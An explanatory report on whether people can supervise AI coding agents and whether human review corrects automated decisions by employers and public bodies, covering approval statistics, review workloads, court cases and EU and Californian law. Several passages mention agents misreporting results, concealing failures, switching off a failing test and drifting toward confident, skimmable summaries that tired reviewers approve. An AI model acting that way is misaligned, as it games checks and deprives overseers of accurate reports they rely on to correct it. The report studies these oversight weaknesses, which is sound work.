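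An organisation with many sites can test any readiness checklist this way. A bank with 40 branches could score each one on review time, authority and fallback, then plant the same errors in every branch's queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If the high-scoring branches catch no more than the others, the bank should change the checklist before spending money on raising the scores.

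## Can people supervise AI agents that act by themselves?

People can supervise AI agents to some extent, mainly by limiting what an agent can do, correcting its plan and checking the result. They are much worse at approving its actions one by one, because an agent may ask for permission dozens of times and nearly every request is harmless. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are already common.

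### What changes when the system acts

An AI agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it, whereas a wrong credit score does no harm until somebody acts on it. Suppose a bank's software wrongly sends late-payment reminders to customers who pay on the last day of the month, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent finishes by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. A person can intervene at six points in this process.

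| Stage | What the agent does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Nothing yet | Limit the files, data and commands it can use |
| Plan | Proposes to change how the program compares dates | Correct or reject the plan |
| Each action | Asks to edit a file or run a command | Approve or refuse |
| During the run | Works through its steps | Watch, and interrupt |
| Pull request | Submits the finished change | Comment, ask for changes or refuse to merge |
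| After release | Nothing more, but the new code is running | Look out for complaints, and revert (undo) the change |

If the agent tests its work on the live system, it may send reminders to 5,000 real customers before the engineer has read any of its code. Reverting the code won't unsend the messages. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and emergency stops may fail for this reason. It also warns that close oversight is costly and reduces the benefit of having an agent.

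The engineer also has far more to read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each instruction led to an average of about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, and some led to over 100 actions. A typical session had about four instructions, which means roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words. If each action had an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake, about a third of such sessions would contain at least one. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, but the engineer would still have to find the rest.

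She also made few of the detailed choices herself. According to Anthropic's automated analysis, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Approving a plan doesn't settle how the agent will carry it out, because the agent works out its steps as it goes and changes them in response to intermediate results, as Lou and colleagues point out.

When several agents work together, one may also fail to pass on something another needs. If one agent changes the format of the payment dates and another still expects the old format, each agent's record may look fine by itself.

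Developers cope with the work of supervising agents by taking shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set controls in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards. But some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky if the agent also wrote the tests, since it may have built the same misunderstanding into both.

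### How often people approve and interrupt

The best-known figures on approvals come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans they are shown. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

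In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, which fits what is known about complacency. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so engineers with something to lose might be more careful.

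Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People refused only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Asking a person to approve each action therefore seems to add little to a good automated check, at least when the danger is visible in the command itself. But Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and did not report how often the check blocks safe commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

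People also approve individual actions less often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes further self-reported data from Anthropic. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

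Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and an engineer would object to four of them. If she reviews each step before it runs, she refuses those four and has no need to interrupt. If she lets the agent run, she can stop it only by interrupting, which she may do up to four times.

More interruptions therefore don't show that she has more control, because she may catch only two of the four steps, or catch all of them only after they have taken effect. The figures also compare different people, and those who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with it from the start.

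### The argument that agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents makes people worse at supervising them. If so, supervision could also get harder over the years. Their argument has four premises, and the evidence for some applies much more directly to today's agents than the evidence for others.

| Premise | Evidence | Where the evidence comes from |
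|---|---|---|
| People can't reliably find an agent's mistakes by reading its finished output, so they have to supervise it as it works | Agents invent tools, misreport results and conceal failures | Language models and agents |
| Supervising a running agent takes more attention than people can keep up | Developers report approving requests without much thought; people defer to automation and stop monitoring it | Partly coding agents, largely older automation |
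| Relying on automation erodes the skill and awareness that supervision needs | Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, research on lost skills, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model | Mostly older automation and chatbots |
| Poor supervision then makes agents harder to supervise | Users prefer agreeable answers, and agents can hide failures | Language models and agents, but the full cycle is a prediction |

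Anthropic's experiment with testers strengthens the second premise because it measured a decline among people who were supervising an agent. But a decline within one session is more likely to come from tiredness or habit than from lost skill.

The third premise, the basis for the paper's slogan "Oversight degrades the overseer", has less support. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and research into other tools, but no tests of people's unaided skill before and after months of supervising an agent. The conflicting results from colonoscopy are a reason not to assume that experienced people lose their skills.

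In the predicted cycle, a company that makes agents counts each approval as a success and trains the next version on it. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the new version produces more of these summaries, and its users have even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it. A company could prevent it by checking a sample of approved work before treating the approvals as evidence of quality.

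Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and because agents change faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's usage data show some adaptation, since experienced users approve less and interrupt more, but the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

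Clearer logs and explanations help, as Mitchell and colleagues agree, but somebody still has to be alert enough to read them and know enough to see what is wrong. Anthropic's data are consistent with this. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the ratings aren't independent.

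The paper proposes changes to the agents and the workplace. Developers could have agents ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind their approval of a risky step. They could also group related changes for review and have software do the checks that need no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate supervisors between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI and stop rewarding them for volume. They could also make sure whoever approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

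Employers could check whether supervision works by planting known errors in an agent's output and comparing the agent's summary with the log of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data against the reviewers. Most of the measures come from research on other kinds of work, so employers should test them before relying on them.

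### A company that doubled its output

The pressure on reviewers is clearest at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

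Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests submitted per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by the tenth month, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, the researchers estimated that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by 1.46. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

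Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

| What people did | Before, out of 100 pull requests | Later, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
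| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The average reviewer therefore apparently wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, and most of the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review. An approval without comment can follow careful reading, but nobody can tell from the record whether it did. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

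Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) report that the size and number of AI-assisted changes strain their attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews. Some find it hard to decide how closely to review a change when they don't know how its author used AI. Most respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) report more pull requests to review and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers.

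### Do steady revert rates show that review is adequate?

The company's usual indicators showed little sign of trouble. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these figures don't show that review was adequate.

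The merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate depends on how many faults get through review and how many of those engineers later notice. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault. Reviewers catch six, and engineers later notice and revert two of the other four. After the workload doubles, reviewers catch only two, and because fewer people now read the code, engineers still notice only two of the remaining eight. The revert rate hasn't changed, but the number of undiscovered faults per 100 changes has risen from two to six.

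Engineers may also repair a faulty change without reverting it. He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. That check was coarse, because the data didn't show which files each change affected.

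A more favourable explanation is that human review had never caught many faults, or that the AI reviewers were just as good at catching them. The company could test this by planting faults in a sample of pull requests and counting how many each kind of reviewer catches. It could also track security problems and service failures, which the revert rate largely misses.

### Senior sign-off

Some organisations have responded by making experienced staff responsible. Amazon, for example, reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Such a rule gives clear authority to stop a bad change to someone who is more likely to recognise one. It may also make juniors check their work before they submit it.

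However, the rule doesn't select the changes that most need her attention. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests had an AI label by the end. A rule covering AI-assisted changes there would send seniors nearly everything their junior colleagues wrote, from a corrected spelling to a new way of calculating interest. The seniors would have little time for each change and might start approving by habit. The rule also depends on people admitting that they used AI.

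A bank could base the need for senior sign-off on what a change can affect, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A senior engineer would have to approve changes to payments or customer data, while a spelling correction on an internal page could go through after automated tests. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. They also recommend setting targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside the targets for output.

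### Steps, plans, limits and audits

The ways of supervising an agent differ most in what they ask of the person.

| Method | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | Stay alert through many harmless requests and judge each one out of context | Dangerous requests look routine |
| Approve a plan | Know the system well enough to notice what the plan leaves out | The agent may depart from the plan |
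| Set limits in advance | Foresee what could go wrong | Mistakes can happen within the limits |
| Audit the results | Work out what the agent did and why, with time to test it | The harm may already have happened |

Unlike the other methods, limits don't depend on anyone's attention once the agent is running. If the agent that fixes the reminders has no access to real customer addresses, it can't write to customers by mistake, however tired the engineer is. But people tend to loosen limits that get in their way. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice means almost anything.

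A plan is short enough to read properly, and users often reject plans, which suggests that they do engage with them. The engineer might notice that the agent has overlooked customers in other time zones. But the plan won't show her that the agent later switched off a failing test, so she also needs to see where its work departed from what she approved.

Audits are useful only if the record allows somebody to judge the agent's reasons. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person can approve an output without understanding it. He proposes that agents record, for each important choice, what would have led them to choose differently. An auditor learns little from "I kept the newer version." If the agent adds that the older version relied on a feature the company had removed, the auditor can check whether that is true, and can test whether the agent chooses the older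 version in a similar case where the feature still exists. The agent may still give a false reason. Lumbroso's evidence is examples from his own projects, not a controlled test.

An audit can also look for patterns across many tasks, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An auditor who reads 50 completed tasks may notice that the agent repeatedly mishandles dates, while each engineer saw only one odd case. The bank can then change the agent's instructions or limits to prevent future mistakes, but this doesn't help customers who have already received a wrong reminder.

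It still makes sense for people to approve the few steps that can't be undone, such as sending messages to customers or deleting records. If only those steps need approval, the engineer might see one request a week instead of 50 in an afternoon. Each request should show her what will happen ("send this message to 5,000 customers") and the message itself, since she can judge those much faster than a line of code.

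## Does human review protect people from wrong decisions by employers and public bodies?

Human review protects people from some wrong decisions, mainly when the reviewer has information the system lacks and the power to act on it. It does little against a bias that shows only across many cases, or against a bad rule that the reviewer has to apply. European and Californian law mostly requires that somebody can intervene, which is easier to arrange than a review that corrects errors.

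### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Another 14 stress officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

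Green argues that these rules assume an ability people don't have. He applies Bainbridge's point about plant operators to public officials, citing experiments on reliance and real cases. Police officers in London, for example, believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct.

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but let judges consult the score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because judges have no reason to look at a score that may not change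 a sentence, and the score can't improve sentences without changing some of them.

He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval for both. Like the EDPS, he wants agencies to fix or withdraw any algorithm that people often have to override.

The argument about legitimacy is stronger because it holds even if reviewers are fairly good. A court or agency can still point to the reviewers instead of asking whether the tool is fit for use. The argument about ability relies partly on studies that score people on how well they predict the outcome the algorithm is designed to predict. A judge who releases a single parent despite a high risk score may predict arrest less accurately and still make a better decision, since she has to weigh more than the risk of arrest.

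### What a reviewer can add

Green acknowledges one case in which reviewers did catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow scores that were wrong because of a technical fault. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

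A reviewer can also consider facts that a system has no field for. An employee's attendance score doesn't show that her father has just died, but her manager may know. However, seeing a score can lead reviewers to give such facts less weight. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

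Finally, review gives affected people somebody to appeal to, and wrong decisions should make up a larger share of appeals than of all decisions. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 benefit claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. An official who checks all of them finds 19 right refusals for every wrong one, so she can easily overturn more right refusals than wrong ones. If 30% of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 4% of the others, she gets 53 appeals, of which 15 are justified, or about 2.5 right refusals for every wrong one. Her overrides are then much more likely to be correct, and the claimants have probably given her new evidence.

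But 35 of the 50 wrongly refused people never appealed. Green points out that a right to ask for human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, and that many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it. Appeals therefore work better in addition to checking than instead of it.

### Judges with risk scores

American judges don't always follow risk scores. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits over the following years. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing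 for different trends between regions.

Automation bias was not the main problem in Kentucky. If the score correctly identified many defendants as safe to release, judges who ignored it kept people in jail unnecessarily, and the defendants needed protection from human discretion. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often override recommendations to release defendants and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

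It is hard to say which overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A randomised experiment partly solves this problem. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed early data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Tentative evidence suggested that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

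*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, is evidence against Green's view. It compared how often each way of deciding would demand cash bail from someone who didn't need it, or fail to demand it from someone who went on to miss court or offend. The judge's decisions were not significantly better with the score than without it, but following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. This shows that overrides can be valuable even when the score adds little. The trial covered only one county and used a simple scoring tool, so judges might not beat a better model.

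### Bias that a reviewer doesn't notice

Reviewers may also accept advice when it fits what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether they were told it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

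In the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, however, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. This is possible, but they had no comparison group of officials from before the scandal. None of the three experiments found that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert, so biased advice may be a danger whether it comes from a machine or a person.

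In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

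This result is not very surprising, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. A recruiter who sees that the system has ranked one woman low and given plausible reasons can't tell whether it would have ranked a man with the same career higher, but someone who compares 500 applications can. An employer that wants to prevent discrimination should therefore test the system on many cases before using it, and also audit the final decisions, since reviewers can add bias of their own.

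### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review can't protect people from a harmful rule that reviewers have to apply. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits during the 2010s and ordered many to repay sums that ruined them. A parliamentary committee described this in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), and the government resigned in January 2021.

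The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff reviewed the high-risk applications by hand but received no information about what had led the model to flag them. Without that information, a reviewer can look for problems in the file but can't judge whether there was a good reason to flag it, and if she assumes there was, she is deferring to the model.

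But much of the harm came from the tax authority's interpretation of the law, under which parents who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. A family that received €10,000 and couldn't prove it had paid the last €500 of its own share might have to repay the whole €10,000. Under this interpretation, which the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019, an official who ignored the risk score and read every page of the file would still have sent the family the same bill.

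In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo about a group of parents whose benefits the authority had stopped. She concluded that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the memo. Fraud investigators had targeted these parents through their childcare agency, so the case did not depend on the risk model.

Training staff about automation bias would have helped only with deference to the model. Only ministers, parliament and the courts could change the repayment rule, and Palmen needed the authority to stop the recoveries, or a superior who would listen to her. An agency investigating a scandal like this should ask, for each wrong decision, what the official could see, what the rules allowed her to do and whether her superiors would have let her do it.

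### What the law requires

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly serious effects | Restricts such decisions and, where it allows them, generally gives people a way to have a human intervene | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design of high-risk AI systems | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
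| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Use of high-risk AI systems | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 947 | Disciplining and dismissing employees | A human must corroborate a decision that relies primarily on a system's output | July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them seriously. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

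Taken literally, the word "solely" would let an organisation avoid the rule by having a clerk approve each decision. Green considers this one of the rule's main weaknesses, but the British and Spanish data protection authorities do not accept a "rubber stamp" as human involvement.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman would have been less protected, because the bank usually can't explain how the agency arrived at the score.

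The ruling applies to a bank that draws strongly on a score, even if the score is accurate and using it this way is sensible. The deciding factor is how far the outcome depends on the score, which the bank's records can help to show. If the bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score and 3% of those above it, a credit officer's signature on each refusal is weak evidence that she made the decision.

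The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when organisations use it for purposes such as hiring, dismissal, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. Its *Article 14* (European Commission, 2026) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

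Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how long a bank gives its officers to review each file. Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requirement addresses the causes of poor review better than a duty to raise awareness would. But the article leaves organisations free to arrange their staff and resources as they choose, and it sets no minimum time for a review.

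Article 14 specifies how many people must check a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if it is considered disproportionate. The exemption therefore covers some of the cases in which a wrong match would do the most harm. Two people checking the same match may also make the same mistake, as pairs did in the flight simulator.

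Article 4 requires organisations to see to their staff's AI literacy, and not only for high-risk systems. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported in May that a provisional agreement had softened this duty from "ensure" to "take measures to support". An employer whose staff attended a course but learned little has supported their literacy but hardly ensured it. The report came before formal adoption, so employers should go by the published regulation.

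That regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. According to an independent guide with the same title, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Until these duties apply, people wronged by a high-risk system have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

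### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's rule for employers is more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's copy of the official text, *SB 947* (2026), the law covers systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. That definition is broad enough to include an attendance tracker.

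An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a human corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision. The employer therefore can't note the reviewer's objection and dismiss the employee based on the output anyway.

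The law sets a low standard for corroboration. The reviewer can check the system's output against personnel files, interviews or examples of the employee's work, or against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, sees 90 idle minutes and corroborates the recommendation. Only a conversation with the worker or her supervisor would reveal that the worker had spent that time helping an injured colleague.

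Senator Jerry McNerney's office promised "independent verification" when he introduced the bill (*McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). By the time the bill passed, the office promised only "verification" (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026), which is more accurate because the check can use the system's own data.

The law also doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes. A manager who glances at the scanner data before she signs could say that she relied primarily on her own judgement. The employer then needn't corroborate anything or send the written notice the law otherwise requires, and the employee may never learn that a system was involved.

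A shift in the burden of proof partly makes up for this. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause is carelessly worded. It refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties cover discipline and termination, so an employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift in an ordinary dismissal.

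Employees can't enforce the clause themselves, because only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. CalMatters' bill history, *SB 947* (2026), shows that legislators removed workers' right to sue and replaced a right to 12 months of their own data with a right to a description of it. Unlike a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, the law doesn't cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

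The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $100 of a manager's time, skipping it saves money when the chance of a penalty is below 20%. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which increases the financial risk for an employer that skips thousands of reviews, but one that skips only a few may see little risk.

### Blame without control

Human review can also harm the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, even if they had very little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

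Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed and that the investigation had been "horrible". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

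As Green accepts, the officers were partly to blame because they could have investigated properly. The idea of a moral crumple zone is a reason to ask what else contributed to an error, but it doesn't excuse someone who had the time and evidence to spot the error and didn't look. If a company's reviewer confirms a wrongful dismissal, somebody else probably chose the software, set the score at which it recommends dismissal and decided how many cases she had to review that day. If an inquiry examines only her decision, the software, the score and the workload will stay the same, and the next reviewer is likely to make the same mistake.

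The company can make this harder by recording who made each of those earlier decisions and reviewing the decisions whenever a serious error comes to light. SB 947 at least puts the penalty on the employer. It protects employees from retaliation for asserting their rights under the law, but it doesn't explicitly protect a reviewer who, in the employer's view, refuses to corroborate too many dismissals.

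### How to tell whether a review was real

A supervisor's right to override an automated decision is, by itself, weak evidence that human review protects workers. SmarterArticles (2026) recounts in *No Robo Bosses Act* that Amazon's lawyer told American labour officials in 2018 that the company's system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon replied to press reports that supervisors could override the system. It had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in about a year, but that number does not show how often supervisors stopped a dismissal.

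Frequent agreement with an algorithm doesn't prove that human review is a sham, although Green reports that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation can interpret the agreement rate once it knows how often the system is wrong. If independent checks show that the system is wrong in 2% of cases, 2,000 cases should contain about 40 errors. If reviewers reversed none of them, they were not correcting errors, however much time they logged.

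An employer can test this directly with closed cases on which an independent panel has agreed. It shows reviewers a recommendation to dismiss on every file, although only half of the files justify it. The results might look like this:

| | Dismissals confirmed when the file justifies them | Dismissals confirmed when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 95% | 90% |
| Company B | 95% | 20% |

Company A's reviewers hardly distinguish between the two kinds of file, so their approval gives workers there almost no protection. Company B's reviewers stop four out of five unjustified dismissals. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. The employer should therefore test reviewers who have used the system for months, and mix the test files into their normal work.

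A good average doesn't prove that a particular dismissed worker got a real review. To judge that, she needs to know what the reviewer examined besides the system's output, what fact settled the case and whether the reviewer could have stopped the dismissal. She can challenge a reason such as "I spoke to the shift supervisor, who confirmed that nobody had asked her to leave her station." The notice under SB 947 has to state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and to name a contact for further questions, but it doesn't have to include the reviewer's reasons.
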